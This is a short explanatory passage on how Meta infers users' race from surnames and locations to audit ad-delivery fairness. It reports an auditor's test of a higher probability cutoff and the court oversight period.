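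Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates it from surnames and locations and assigns a person to a category only if the probability is at least 50%. When Guidehouse raised this cutoff to 60% in tests on synthetic data, the share of ads within the 5% limit fell from 54.1% to 52.2%, while the share within the 10% limit rose from 78.6% to 80.5%. Shifts of that size would not have changed whether Meta passed, but they would matter to a company that only just met its targets. Court oversight of the system was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.
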